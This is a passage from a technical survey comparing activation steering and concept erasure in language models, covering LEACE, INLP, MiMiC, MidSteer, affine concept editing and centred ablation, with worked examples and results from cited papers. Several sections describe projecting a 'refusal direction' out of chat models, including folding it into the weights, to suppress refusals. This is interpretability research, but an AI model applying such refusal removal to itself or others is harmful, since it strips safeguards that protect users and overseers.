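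The next table also shows how each edit affects the groups. The mean squared change depends on the overall covariance, Σ = [[5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.25]]. For the orthogonal projection, it is δᵀΣδ / ‖δ‖² = 23.25/5 = 4.65. For LEACE, the multiple of δ subtracted has variance 12/16 = 0.75, and multiplying by ‖δ‖² = 5 gives 3.75. The last column gives the error of the best new linear probe, assuming Gaussian groups.

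| Edit | h becomes | Gap between averages | Mean squared change | Error of new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 24% |
| Subtract δ | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 5 | 24% |
| Orthogonal projection | (0.2, −0.4) | (0, 0) | 4.65 | 50% |
| LEACE | (0.5, −0.25) | (0, 0) | 3.75 | 50% |
| INLP, one round | (2, −1) | (1.2, −0.6) | 2.4 | 36% |

Subtracting δ changes the activations the most but erases nothing. The orthogonal projection sends (3, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point, so subtracting δ before projecting gives the same result as projecting alone.

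INLP and LEACE measure activations along the same direction and move them all onto the same line, where the Fisher probe's reading is zero. They differ only in the direction they move each activation. INLP moves it to the nearest point on the line, which makes the smallest change but leaves the two groups with different averages along the line. LEACE moves it along δ, which gives the groups the same average.

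### Why steering works without erasing

A retrained probe adapts to an edit, but the later layers of a language model keep the same weights, so they behave more like the old probe. Subtracting δ removes no information, but it makes a probe with a fixed threshold detect the concept much less often. In the example, the Fisher probe with its threshold at zero detects the concept in 76% of the texts that have it before the subtraction and in 24% after. Its false positive rate falls from 24% to 2%.

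The algebra is simple for any fixed linear score b + βᵀh. Addition turns it into

(b + αβᵀv) + βᵀh,

which has the same weights and a new threshold. Projection from the origin turns it into

b + (β − (βᵀw)m)ᵀh,

which has the same threshold and new weights. A steered model therefore still distinguishes between texts along the direction, but it does so from a shifted starting point. After a projection along δ, the score can no longer separate the groups on average.

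Real layers are not linear, so this describes their response only approximately. It still explains how an edit can strongly change a model's behaviour without changing a retrained probe's accuracy.

### What later layers do with each edit

Write F(h) for everything a layer adds to the residual stream. One layer after an additive edit, the stream is

h + αv + F(h + αv),

and αv is still in it. One layer after an orthogonal projection P along a unit vector u, the stream is Ph + F(Ph). Its component along u is uᵀF(Ph), which is whatever the layer has just written there. A layer can therefore restore the component that the projection removed.

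*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) follows an added vector v, scaled by α, to the end of the network. The final residual stream equals the original activation, plus αv, plus the sum of what the later layers add. Each layer normalises its input, rescaling it to a standard size, so that sum stays within a fixed bound however large α becomes. The later layers therefore can't cancel a large αv, though they might cancel a small one. Since the model also normalises the stream before computing its predictions, a very large αv leaves the text with little influence on them.

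However, a steering vector that reaches later layers won't necessarily affect them. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for single layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the vectors at layers 23 and 24 worked less well than those at neighbouring layers. Moving the insertion point from layer 24 to just after the input normalisation of layer 25 closed the gap, because the normalisation had been limiting the vector's effect.

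A property erased at one layer can return in the next. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to the output of the first of a transformer's 12 layers to erase information about how spread out a galaxy looks. Before the edit, a linear probe explained 90% of the variation in this property, and afterwards it explained none. After the attention part of the next layer, a new probe explained 91%, almost exactly as much as in the unedited model.

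The eraser was fitted to the average activation over all of a galaxy's tokens. Attention weights tokens differently, so it could probably rebuild the erased property from patterns that the average hides. The edit still had an effect at the end of the network, where the variation in redshift that a probe could explain fell by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for an eraser fitted to shuffled labels. The rebuilt property was as easy to read as the original, but it did not fully replace it in the rest of the computation.

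How well BERT recovered an erased concept depended on the layer it was erased from. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove parts of speech from one layer, then trained new probes on all the layers after it. The later probes came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy when any of the first seven layers was edited, but fell 17 to 46 points short when the edit was in the upper layers. The pattern reversed when the word was replaced with a mask token, so that BERT had to infer it from context. After erasure from layer 2, later probes then reached only 33% to 42% accuracy. Some of the poor recovery may reflect INLP's damage to other information that later layers would have needed to rebuild the concept.

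### One layer or many

Researchers often project an erased direction out at every layer so that later layers can't write it back. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) used one mean difference for both kinds of edit. It added the vector at the layer it came from, but projected it out at every layer and token position, both before and after attention. Repeated projections don't accumulate, whereas adding αv at each of 80 layers would add 80αv to the residual stream, plus whatever the layers write in response. Researchers who add a vector at many layers therefore have to reduce its strength.

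Wehner and colleagues report that editing all layers is generally assumed to steer more effectively and to harm general ability more, but they knew of no experiment that had demonstrated this.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) followed the same pattern with Llama 3.3 70B. On 42 of 100 requests, the model had replied with clarifying questions or otherwise failed to engage with the task. The paper used half of the requests to compute the difference in mean activations at layer 40 between these cases and the rest, and tested the resulting vector on the other half. Adding the vector at layer 40 raised the rate of such replies from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Projecting the same direction out at all 80 layers lowered the rate only from 42% to 18%, or from 46% to 10% when the halves were swapped. Projecting out a random direction made almost no difference.

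Subtraction at one layer thus had a larger effect than projection at 80 layers, but the doses weren't equal. The subtracted vector was about as long as a typical activation at that layer, so it could push the component far below zero, whereas projection only sets it to zero. The behaviour that survived projection may also have depended on other directions. A direction found at layer 40 may not be the mean difference at layer 60, so projecting it out at every layer removes that direction but doesn't guarantee linear guardedness at every layer. Concept scrubbing fits a new eraser at each layer for that purpose.

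Where the edit sits within a layer also matters. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* edits the whole residual stream at one layer's output, so that no information can flow around the edit. Later layers may still rebuild the concept from what a linear edit leaves behind, as they did in the astronomy model. The scrubbing experiments in *LEACE* edit just after the normalisation at each layer's input, so the edit applies directly to the numbers the layer uses. If the edit came before the normalisation, the concept could reappear at once, because rescaling each activation by its own length can make equal group averages unequal again. But the residual stream bypasses the normalisation and carries the concept on to the next layer, so the edit has to be repeated at every layer.

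### Which edits can become part of the weights

An edit kept separate from the model needs extra code every time the model runs. We can instead write some edits permanently into the model's parameters, and we can use the shared formula to tell which ones.

As with inference-time intervention, a constant steering vector can be built into the model as a bias, a fixed vector that a layer adds to its output. Adding αv to the output bias of one layer, or creating that bias if the model has none, steers the residual stream at the next layer. This is exactly equivalent to steering only when the edit applies at every token position, so it can't exactly reproduce activation addition or contrastive activation addition in their original forms.

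A projection changes weights. Suppose that part of a layer writes Wx + b to the stream. Projecting u out of its output gives

P(Wx + b) = (W − uuᵀW)x + (b − uuᵀb),

so editing the matrix and the bias once has the same effect as projecting every time. Arditi and colleagues apply this to everything that writes to the stream: the token and position embeddings, the output matrices of the attention and multilayer perceptron parts, and any output biases. If the stream starts without a component along u and no layer ever adds one, the component remains zero throughout. The edited model is mathematically identical to one with a projection at every point.

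Projecting u out of the stream at only one layer is harder to build into the weights. The stream there is the sum of everything the earlier layers have written, and those layers also use one another's output, so removing u from their matrices would change their computations too. Changing the matrices that read the stream afterwards doesn't reproduce the edit either, because the normalisation in between depends on the length of the whole activation, including its component along u.

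An edit to the output of a single attention or perceptron part avoids this problem, and *MidSteer* uses such an edit to steer with no extra computation. Oblique projections also work there. For LEACE, the new matrix is PW and the new bias is Pb + (I − P)μ, where P = I − δmᵀ. The scrubbing edits differ between layers, but they can also be folded in because they come directly before the matrices that read the normalised input, and an affine map followed by a matrix is still affine.

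The piecewise operation of representation engineering can't be absorbed into a fixed matrix and bias, because the amount it adds jumps from −1 to +1 as the activation crosses zero, and a fixed matrix and bias can't reproduce a jump.

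## Under what conditions is erasure exactly steering?

Adding the same vector to every activation never erases a concept. Erasure and steering can be exactly the same edit only if the edit treats texts with the concept differently from texts without it, or if "steering" means something other than adding a fixed vector. The published proofs rely on one of these two conditions.

### Adding a different amount to each group

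Suppose we know the concept label of every text we edit. To erase the concept, we have to give the two groups the same average. Let d₁ be the average movement of texts with the concept and d₀ that of texts without it. The two averages meet exactly when d₀ − d₁ = δ. Within a group, the cheapest way to achieve a given average movement is to move every text by the same vector, because any variation adds to the average squared change. The cost is then p‖d₁‖² + (1 − p)‖d₀‖², where p is the share of texts with the concept, and minimising it gives

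h' = h + (p − Z)δ.

Texts with the concept move by −(1 − p)δ and texts without it by pδ. If the groups are the same size, each moves by half of δ towards the other.

EleutherAI calls this edit oracle LEACE because it must be given each text's true label. The edit uses regression to predict the activation from the label, then subtracts the part of the prediction that varies with the label. EleutherAI's proof covers any number of classes.

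In the small picture, Oracle LEACE moves each ellipse one unit, so that the two coincide at (2, 1). The average squared change is 1, half of LEACE's. Oracle LEACE also keeps the full scatter of both groups, whereas LEACE flattens all the dots onto a line.

In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that a deep network trained from scratch on the edited activations was often better at extracting the concept than one trained on the original activations. The edit depends on the label, so it can add information about the label to the activations even as it makes the averages equal.

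For example, suppose each activation is a single number, either 0 or 1. In the group with the concept, 70% are 1, and in an equally large group without it, 30% are 1. No classifier can identify the group correctly more than 70% of the time. The mean difference is 0.4, so oracle LEACE subtracts 0.2 from each activation in the first group and adds 0.2 to each in the second. This makes both means 0.5, but the first group now contains only the values −0.2 and 0.8, and the second only 0.2 and 1.2. A nonlinear classifier can therefore identify the group every time.

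Ordinary LEACE can't have this effect because it computes its output from the activation alone, and processing the activation can't add information about the label. EleutherAI recommends ordinary LEACE whenever a network will be trained on the result. It suspects that oracle LEACE is most useful inside a model with frozen weights, which can't learn the pattern.

### Moving only one group

Singh and colleagues ask a slightly different question, which suits steering better. They want toxic activations to become like harmless ones and harmless ones to stay where they are. Among affine edits that change only one group and give both groups the same average, they prove that the smallest is a translation by the mean difference. To remove a concept, the edit subtracts δ from texts that have it:

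h' = h − Zδ.

If we set d₀ = 0, the argument above gives the same answer and shows that even a nonlinear edit could not do the same with a smaller average squared change. That change is p‖δ‖², compared with p(1 − p)‖δ‖² for oracle LEACE, so it is twice as large when the groups are equal in size.

The outputs of the two edits differ only by the constant vector pδ. A newly trained classifier would therefore do equally well on either, although a frozen model may respond differently. Both edits belong to the family

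h' = h + (c − Z)δ,

which removes each text's own label and inserts the value c in its place. Setting c = p gives oracle LEACE, and setting c to 0 or 1 steers every text to one side. In this family, erasing a concept and steering towards or away from it are the same operation with different values of c.

Singh and colleagues present their theorem as a justification for steering vectors, including those used in inference-time intervention. The theorem justifies using δ, at its full length, as the steering vector. But inference-time intervention and contrastive activation addition also shift texts already on the desired side, which the theorem rules out.

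Selective steering also needs a label for each activation, which is rarely available when a model generates text. Singh and colleagues estimated it, using a small neural network for gender in biographies. For toxicity they checked which group's average was closer. If the estimate selects a share t of the texts with the concept and a share f of those without it, the remaining gap is

δ' = (1 − t + f)δ.

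Their gender classifier was 96.8% accurate. If its errors fell equally on both groups, about 6% of the gap would remain. In the small picture, choosing the closer average gives t = 0.76 and f = 0.24, which leaves 48% of the gap.

### Matching the scatter as well

After a translation the groups have the same average, but one may still be more spread out than the other, which a nonlinear classifier can detect. Singh and colleagues therefore derive a second edit, MiMiC (minimally modified counterfactuals), which also matches the covariances. Write μ₁ and Σ₁ for the average and covariance of texts with the concept, and μ₀ and Σ₀ for those of texts without it. The edit leaves the second group alone and maps the first by

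h' = μ₀ + A(h − μ₁), where A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₀ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2).

Multiplying out AΣ₁A gives Σ₀, so the moved group has the same covariance as its target. In one dimension, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the groups already have the same covariance, A is the identity and MiMiC reduces to the translation.

Suppose the group to be moved has average (3, 1) and variances of 4 and 1, while its target has average (1, 1) and a variance of 1 in both directions, with no correlations in either group. MiMiC then halves horizontal deviations from the average. A text at (5, 1), 2 units to the right of its group's average, lands at (2, 1), 1 unit to the right of the target average. The translation alone would have moved it to (3, 1).

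Optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another by moving it as little as possible, leads to the same formula. When movement is measured by squared distance and both distributions are Gaussian, MiMiC is the optimal map, a result that Singh and colleagues credit to Knott and Smith in 1984. The edited group then has exactly the same distribution as its target, so no classifier, linear or not, can separate them. The edit therefore both erases the concept completely and steers every text to the target.

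Without the Gaussian assumption, the guarantee covers only averages and covariances. It still implies that the average squared distance between two texts from the same group is no smaller than between two texts from different groups. But smaller clusters of texts that share a label can remain.

The constraints alone determine A only among matrices that stretch without rotating. If both groups have circular scatter, for instance, any rotation around the average also preserves that scatter, and the goal of a small change rules out these rotations. This contradicts the appendix to the paper, which states that the constraints alone determine A, making that goal irrelevant.

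### When orthogonal projection is LEACE

*MidSteer*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proves an equivalence that doesn't require labels at the time of the edit. If activations have zero mean and their covariance is the identity matrix, then the orthogonal projection

h' = h − (sᵀh)s, where s = δ/‖δ‖,

is the smallest affine edit that erases the concept, which makes it LEACE. The proof is short. With these activations, the whitening step in LEACE does nothing and the reference point is the origin, so only the projection remains.

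The paper describes this as a link between standard steering and concept erasure, but it uses "steering" broadly. It defines steering as h + αs, then replaces the constant α with −sᵀh, which turns the addition into a projection. The theorem therefore connects two ways of erasing a concept and doesn't cover contrastive activation addition.

*MidSteer* also treats scaling s to length 1 as optional, but the theorem requires it. If we used the unscaled δ from the small picture, which has length 2, the edit would remove four times the right amount and leave a gap of −3δ.

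The assumption of white activations is much stronger than necessary. LEACE and orthogonal projection both move activations along δ, so they are the same edit whenever they also agree on the amount:

δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = δᵀh / ‖δ‖².

This is true for every h exactly when

Σδ = λδ for some number λ, and δᵀμ = 0.

Under the first condition, δ is an eigenvector of the covariance Σ with eigenvalue λ, so Σ⁻¹δ = δ/λ. The factor λ cancels, and both edits measure along δ. The second condition requires a zero mean only along δ, so both edits use the same reference point. The variances in other directions can differ by any amount. For 4,096-dimensional activations, an identity covariance fixes about 8.4 million variances and covariances, while the eigenvector condition imposes only 4,095 equations.

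The mean difference δ is an eigenvector of the total covariance Σ exactly when it is an eigenvector of the within-group covariance Σ_W, and this is also when the Fisher direction points along δ. The Fisher direction is the best linear probe for Gaussian groups, so the orthogonal projection can equal LEACE only if that probe points along the mean difference.

If δ is an eigenvector but the mean along it isn't zero, projecting from the origin is the same as applying LEACE and then subtracting the constant steering vector (δᵀμ/‖δ‖²)δ.

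If δ isn't an eigenvector, the orthogonal projection still erases the concept but changes the activations more than necessary. When the largest variance is κ times the smallest, the projection's average squared change can be up to (κ + 1)²/(4κ) times that of LEACE, even with the overall average as the reference point. For κ = 100, this limit is about 25.5.

### Swapping one concept for another

*MidSteer* extends the covariance approach from deleting a concept to replacing it. The first of its two edits, LEACE-Switch, is the doubled version of LEACE that reverses the covariance with the label. For a two-valued concept, the formula is

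h' = h − 2δ · δᵀΣ⁺(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁺δ).

When the activations are white with zero mean, this is a reflection, h − 2(sᵀh)s. The weaker pair of conditions is again sufficient.

LEACE-Switch always works in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. It also assumes that every text belongs to one of the two groups, which is reasonable for "toxic or not" but not for "horse or motorcycle".

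The second edit, also called MidSteer, drops both restrictions. Let c₁ be the covariance of the activations with the label of the source concept, and c₂ their covariance with the label of the target concept. The edit has to give the source label the covariance that the target label had before, Cov(h', Z₁) = c₂. The general solution is

h' = h + W⁺(Wc₂ − Wc₁)(Wc₁)⁺W(h − μ),

where W is the whitening matrix from LEACE. With one source and one target, it simplifies to

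h' = h + (c₂ − c₁) · c₁ᵀΣ⁺(h − μ) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁺c₁).

The edit measures how much of the source concept an activation contains and moves the activation along the difference between the covariances c₁ and c₂. Setting c₂ = 0 gives LEACE, and c₂ = −c₁ gives LEACE-Switch. c₁ must be non-zero, since otherwise the source concept can't be measured linearly from the activations. In tests with an image generator, MidSteer changed horses into motorcycles and barely affected requests for motorcycles.

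MidSteer matches covariances, which also matches averages only if the two concepts are equally common in the data used to fit the edit. If a share p₁ of the data has the source concept and a share p₂ has the target, MidSteer sends the source average to μ + c₂/p₁, whereas the target average is μ + c₂/p₂. LEACE-Switch has the same limitation. If 10% of texts have the concept, it sends their average to μ − 0.9δ, which is nine times as far from the overall average as the average of the texts without the concept. The translation of Singh and colleagues matches the averages whatever the proportions, but it needs the labels.

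### Erasing, then decoding with another label

All these edits can leave nonlinear traces of a concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) showed that under certain assumptions a nonlinear eraser can also steer exactly. The method uses two small neural networks. An encoder e turns the activation h into a code, and a decoder d is trained to reconstruct h from the code and the concept label. The training loss penalises reconstruction errors and any statistical dependence between the code and the label, so the code should keep everything except the concept. Steering consists of giving the decoder the same code with a different label.

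The theorem makes five assumptions:

- the activation is a function f(U, Z) of the concept label Z and some other content U, and no two combinations give the same activation;
- U and Z are independent;
- the decoder reconstructs every activation perfectly from the code and the true label;
- the code is independent of the label;
- no rearrangement of the possible values of U, apart from leaving them all in place, preserves their probabilities.

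Under these assumptions, decoding with a new label z' gives exactly f(U, z'), the activation with the same content and the new concept value.

The proof compares the codes that the same content receives under different labels. Perfect reconstruction means that, for any one label, different contents have different codes. Since the codes are independent of the label, their distribution is the same for every label. If the same content had different codes under two labels, matching the codes would therefore give a rearrangement of U that preserves its probabilities, which the last assumption rules out. The code therefore depends only on the content, and the decoder can attach any label to it.

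Without the last assumption, erasure can be perfect while steering fails. Suppose the content is a fair coin toss, and the encoder records heads as 1 when the label Z is 0, but as 0 when Z is 1. The code contains no information about Z, and the decoder can recover the toss if it knows the label. But changing the label also flips the decoded toss. If the coin were biased, erasure would not be perfect, because the code would be 1 more often under one label than under the other.

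Simai and colleagues call this assumption mild, which is true for discrete content. But a continuous distribution always has rearrangements that preserve it, so the exact theorem doesn't carry over to continuous activations. In practice this may not matter much. In their simulation, steering had a squared error of 0.011 relative to the correct activation, compared with 1.53 for leaving the activation unchanged, even though U was drawn from a symmetric Gaussian. Networks that vary smoothly probably tend not to learn such arbitrary rearrangements.

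In the same simulation, as the dependence between U and Z increased from none to complete, the error rose gradually from 0.011 to 0.206. The concept stayed unreadable throughout, but the code lost more and more of the part of U that was tied to the concept. Steering success, as measured by a fixed classifier, was 100% at every level of dependence, so this measure did not reflect the increase in error.

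On BERT representations of biographies, the code reduced a nonlinear gender classifier's accuracy to about 56%, close to the 54% from always guessing the majority gender. It kept profession accuracy at about 74%, compared with 61% for the best earlier nonlinear method. For steering on the same data, it did no better than Singh and colleagues' translation. When representations were converted from female to male, a frozen classifier labeled 99.92% of the code's results as male, compared with 99.97% of the translation's. Profession accuracy was 78.2% with both.

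The difference is in how well the original label can be recovered from the edited activations. Simai and colleagues trained new nonlinear probes to recover it from states near the output of two language models.

| Edit | Toxicity, Qwen2.5-7B | Gender, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 78.1% |
| Translation by the mean difference | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| Activation addition | 100.0% | 99.3% |
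| MiMiC | 71.3% | 89.1% |
| Erase, then decode | 77.1% | 63.3% |

The translation made the original label easier to recover, as EleutherAI had warned about oracle LEACE. Adding one vector to every state couldn't have changed these figures, so the increase for activation addition must also come from moving the two groups differently. For toxicity, the topic of the prompt alone predicts the label with 71.4% accuracy, so no method could reduce accuracy much below that without also removing content.

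The trained networks didn't fully satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A statistical test on tweets labelled by dialect detected no dependence between code and label in samples of 1,000, but did in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. Imperfect reconstruction was a bigger problem. When the decoder's output replaced the state of Qwen2.5-7B at every token, perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding with the original label, which involves no steering, damaged the text in the same way.

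For generation, Simai and colleagues therefore used a different edit:

h' = h + β[d(e(h), z') − d(e(h), z)].

With β = 1 and perfect reconstruction, this equals the original conversion. Otherwise it is an additive edit whose vector depends on the activation. It keeps the original state, including any traces of the concept that the difference doesn't cancel. It also treats every state as toxic, so it doesn't need to predict labels. At β = 1 it lowered the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074, with a perplexity of 3.81. Activation addition reached 0.076 with a perplexity of 4.03, and its output was slightly less close to the prompt's topic.

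### Do real activations meet the conditions?

Oracle LEACE and the one-sided translation make no assumptions about the covariance, but the equivalence between orthogonal projection and LEACE requires one. So does a related argument for addition. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) considers a path that always moves an activation in the direction that raises the odds of the concept fastest. If both groups are Gaussian with an identity covariance, that direction is δ everywhere, so a single addition of δ follows the path exactly. With any other shared covariance Σ_W, the path would follow the Fisher direction instead.

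Measured activations are far from white. If 4,096-dimensional activations had an identity covariance, it would take 2,048 principal components to explain half of their variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components explain 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models whose activations become very large in those layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Models whose activations grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, need hundreds. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that what each layer of a Llama model adds to the residual stream is also concentrated, in about 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions.

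Some of this inequality comes from the first token of a text, which often has an enormous activation. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that making this activation larger relative to the others concentrates more of the total in one direction. Fitting an edit only to last-token activations avoids that effect, so the covariance of those activations may be less extreme than figures for whole texts suggest.

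*EigenTrack* (2025) argues the opposite, that normalisation and training leave activations with roughly zero mean and weak correlations. But the theorem requires each number in an activation to average to zero across texts. Layer normalisation doesn't ensure this, because it subtracts the average of the numbers within a single activation. The paper's own experiments also found that factual text produces a few dominant directions.

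The mean activation can be far from zero. If it were zero, activations for unrelated texts would have an average cosine similarity of about 0. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports about 0.99 for BERT. For Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, it reports 0.9999 for the final internal state and 0.453 for outputs averaged over tokens. A large mean doesn't matter if it is perpendicular to δ, but it is unlikely to be close enough to perpendicular by chance. By a rough calculation, an average cosine of 0.99 puts the mean about ten times as far from the origin as a typical activation is from the mean. Even along a random direction, the origin would then typically be about ten standard deviations from the mean.

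Unequal variances alone don't rule out the equivalence either, since δ could be an eigenvector. The Fisher direction would then match δ, but the two were far from matching in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's measurements on Gemma 2 9B. The experiments in *MidSteer* give more direct evidence. If the activations had met the conditions, orthogonal projection and LEACE would have had identical effects at any strength. When both removed five times the measured amount of toxicity in Llama-2-7B-chat, the average score out of 10 for preserving unrelated concepts fell from 8.46 to 3.11 with orthogonal projection and stayed at 8.47 with LEACE.

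## What value should a removed concept be given?

Projecting out a direction gives every text the same component along it, and researchers have to choose what that component should be. Plain directional ablation and INLP set it to zero. Directional ablation is the steering literature's name for orthogonal projection from the origin. LEACE uses the average over all texts, and affine concept editing, a method from late 2024, uses the average over texts without the concept.

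An edit that deletes δ guards the concept whatever value it inserts, so the theory of erasure doesn't determine which value to use. But the later layers of a language model process the inserted value as if it came from the text.

### Three values for one component

Let μ₀ be the average activation of texts without the concept, so that the overall average is μ = μ₀ + pδ, where p is the share of texts with the concept. An orthogonal projection along δ with reference point h₀ gives every text the component δᵀh' = δᵀh₀. The possible reference points give

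- δᵀh' = 0 for the origin;
- δᵀh' = δᵀμ₀ for the average without the concept;
- δᵀh' = δᵀμ₀ + p‖δ‖² for the overall average.

Setting the component along δ to zero matches either average only if that average is itself zero along δ. The two averages are equal along δ only if δ = 0, in which case there is nothing to erase. INLP has the same problem along its classifier's weights β, where the two averages differ by pβᵀδ.

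In the small picture, the groups average (1, 1) and (3, 1), and the projection replaces h₁.

| Reference point | h₁ after the edit | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 0 | 7 |
| Average without the concept | 1 | 4 |
| Overall average | 2 | 3 |

The last column shows why LEACE uses the overall average. The proof in *LEACE* splits the mean squared change into the change in the centred activations and the squared distance that the edit moves the overall average. The second part is zero only if the overall average stays in place. Using the overall average therefore minimises the size of the edit, but the guarantee does not depend on it.

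The value LEACE gives a removed concept also depends on how common the concept was in the fitting data. If half the texts had the concept, LEACE puts the average edited text halfway from lacking it to having it, and if a tenth had it, a tenth of the way. Using μ₀ as the reference point instead removes this dependence by subtracting pδ from every LEACE output.

### Affine concept editing

Arditi and colleagues found that a single mean difference could control refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline requests. Projecting out this direction suppressed refusal, and adding it induced refusal. One direction can therefore serve for both removal and addition, but the result doesn't show that zero is the right value for a removed behaviour.

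Thomas Marshall, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that nothing justifies treating the origin as the point where a behaviour is absent. Typical activations are often far from the origin, and the typical level of most behaviours isn't "none". They therefore measure the behaviour from a reference point h₀ and set it to a chosen level α:

h' = h − (δᵀ(h − h₀) / ‖δ‖²) δ + αδ.

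Directional ablation and contrastive activation addition each use only some of these terms. Ablation subtracts the component along δ and leaves out the terms containing h₀ and α. Addition keeps the αδ term but doesn't subtract anything.

Two requirements determine the remaining choices. At α = 0, the edited activations should have the same average as activations from texts without the behaviour, and at α = 1, the same average as activations from texts with it. The first requirement gives h₀ = μ₀. Subtracting it from the second shows that the added vector must be δ at its full length. Components at right angles to δ need no correction, because the two groups already have the same average in those directions.

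Using the overall average as the reference point is the same as setting α = p, and plain ablation is the same as setting α = −δᵀμ₀/‖δ‖², which is −0.5 in the small picture. All of these edits delete δ, so affine concept editing erases the original label even at α = 1, when it gives every text the behaviour.

Marshall and colleagues report that Arditi and colleagues projected out the refusal direction and then added δ back, which restored refusal. In the small picture, this combined edit sets h₁ to 0 + 2 = 2, halfway to the average of the group with the concept. By the formula, it would reach that average only if δᵀμ₀ were zero.

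### The experiments on refusal

Marshall and colleagues tested their method on ten open-weight models, using Llama 3 70B to judge whether each answer was a refusal. They edited every token at the output of one layer near the middle of the network, which they chose by inspecting the results. They aimed for what they call standardised control, in which α alone determines whether the model refuses, whatever the request.

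With addition alone, whether Llama 3 8B refused still depended on the request as well as the steering strength. Affine concept editing brought the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests much closer together. The two rates were nearly equal at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, somewhat beyond the 0 and 1 that the derivation recommends. Affine concept editing also improved control of the other models, although some were hard to steer with any method.

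The evidence about the reference point comes mainly from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. Plain ablation made this model produce nonsense, while the affine edit at α = 0 gave coherent text. After inspecting the activations, Marshall and colleagues concluded that plain ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. We would expect this if the origin were far from both groups along δ. However, they give only one example of the failure and don't report how often it occurs. They also don't say whether they applied plain ablation at one layer or, like Arditi and colleagues, at all of them, so the number of edited layers could account for part of the difference.

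In preliminary trials, LEACE didn't improve control and often made it worse. Unlike affine concept editing, LEACE measures along the Fisher direction and uses the overall average as its reference point, and either difference could be responsible. Estimating a full covariance matrix from too few prompts could also produce a poor measuring direction. Without details of the trials, the result is weak evidence against any particular part of LEACE.

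### Later tests of the reference point

In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) ran a more controlled comparison on eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They edited only the last layer's output, where they could calculate the effect exactly. Apart from a rescaling that doesn't change which token ranks first, ablating a direction there changes each next-token score by an amount fixed for that token, multiplied by the cosine between the activation and the ablated direction. Ordinary text is therefore unaffected only if this cosine is zero.

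Zero is usually not a neutral value for a removed concept, because last-layer activations cluster around a shared average far from the origin. If the ablated direction overlaps with that average, setting the component to zero also changes texts unrelated to the concept. In Llama-3.2-3B, the mean cosine with the refusal direction was 0.32 for requests that tend to draw refusals and −0.28 for ordinary ones. Zero was therefore close to the midpoint between the groups, and plain ablation pushed ordinary requests towards refusal and the others away from it.

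Dang and Ngo compared two corrections. One keeps the direction and measures from the average of ordinary requests, which is affine concept editing with α = 0. The other, centred ablation, keeps the origin but removes the shared average from the direction. If u is the original direction, μ̂ is the direction of the average for ordinary requests, and both have length 1, the new direction is

u_c ∝ u − (uᵀμ̂)μ̂.

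The average ordinary activation then has essentially no component along u_c, so projecting from the origin leaves it in place.

Plain ablation made Gemma-2-9B repeat itself on half of the prompts. Centred ablation reduced this to 1%. With either correction, the rate was at most 4.2% for every model. The reference point can therefore determine whether a model produces usable text, even in ordinary transformers.

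But shifting the reference point did not reliably protect ordinary answers. Dang and Ngo counted an answer as rewritten if its text was less than 50% similar to the unedited answer. On the four models with the largest overlap uᵀμ̂, centred ablation preserved 12 to 40 percentage points more ordinary answers than plain ablation. On three of those models, the affine edit rewrote 39 to 46 points more answers than centred ablation, so it preserved at most about one percentage point more than plain ablation, and probably fewer.

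The reason is that subtracting a constant corrects only the average. Let ω be the overlap between u and μ̂, and let a(h) be the length of an activation's component along μ̂, with average ā over ordinary texts. The affine edit then measures approximately

uᵀ(h − μ₀) = √(1 − ω²) u_cᵀh + ω(a(h) − ā).

The last term averages to zero over ordinary texts but varies from text to text, so the edit moves the activations for some texts a long way. Centred ablation doesn't measure this component.

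In exchange, centred ablation no longer erases the concept. Because u_c isn't parallel to δ, projecting it out leaves a gap of length ω‖δ‖ between the group averages, which is 44% of the original gap in Llama-3.2-3B. In the two-dimensional example, u_c points along (1, −1). The group without the concept keeps its average of (1, 1), while the other group's average moves from (3, 1) to (2, 2), so a new linear probe could still separate the groups.

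The problem also occurred with happiness, sadness, anger and fear. Within each model, centring spared the most unrelated text for the emotions whose directions overlapped most with the shared average. But ablation at normal strength changed the judged emotion by only 2.9 points on average, so a better reference point doesn't make a direction effective. The results also may not apply to edits at middle layers, where later layers can respond in more complicated ways.

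The comparison by Siu and colleagues covers middle layers, but it doesn't show which reference point is better because they applied plain ablation at every layer and affine concept editing at only one. They divided each method's improvement on a target behaviour by its unintended effect on other behaviours. For reducing bias, plain ablation had the higher ratio in all three models, at 5.2 to 6.9 compared with 2.0 to 4.2 for the affine edit. For reducing hallucination, the affine edit had a higher ratio in Qwen-2.5-7B (1.20 compared with 0.49), about the same ratio in Llama-3.1-8B and a lower one in Gemma-2-2B.

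### Deleting information without inserting any

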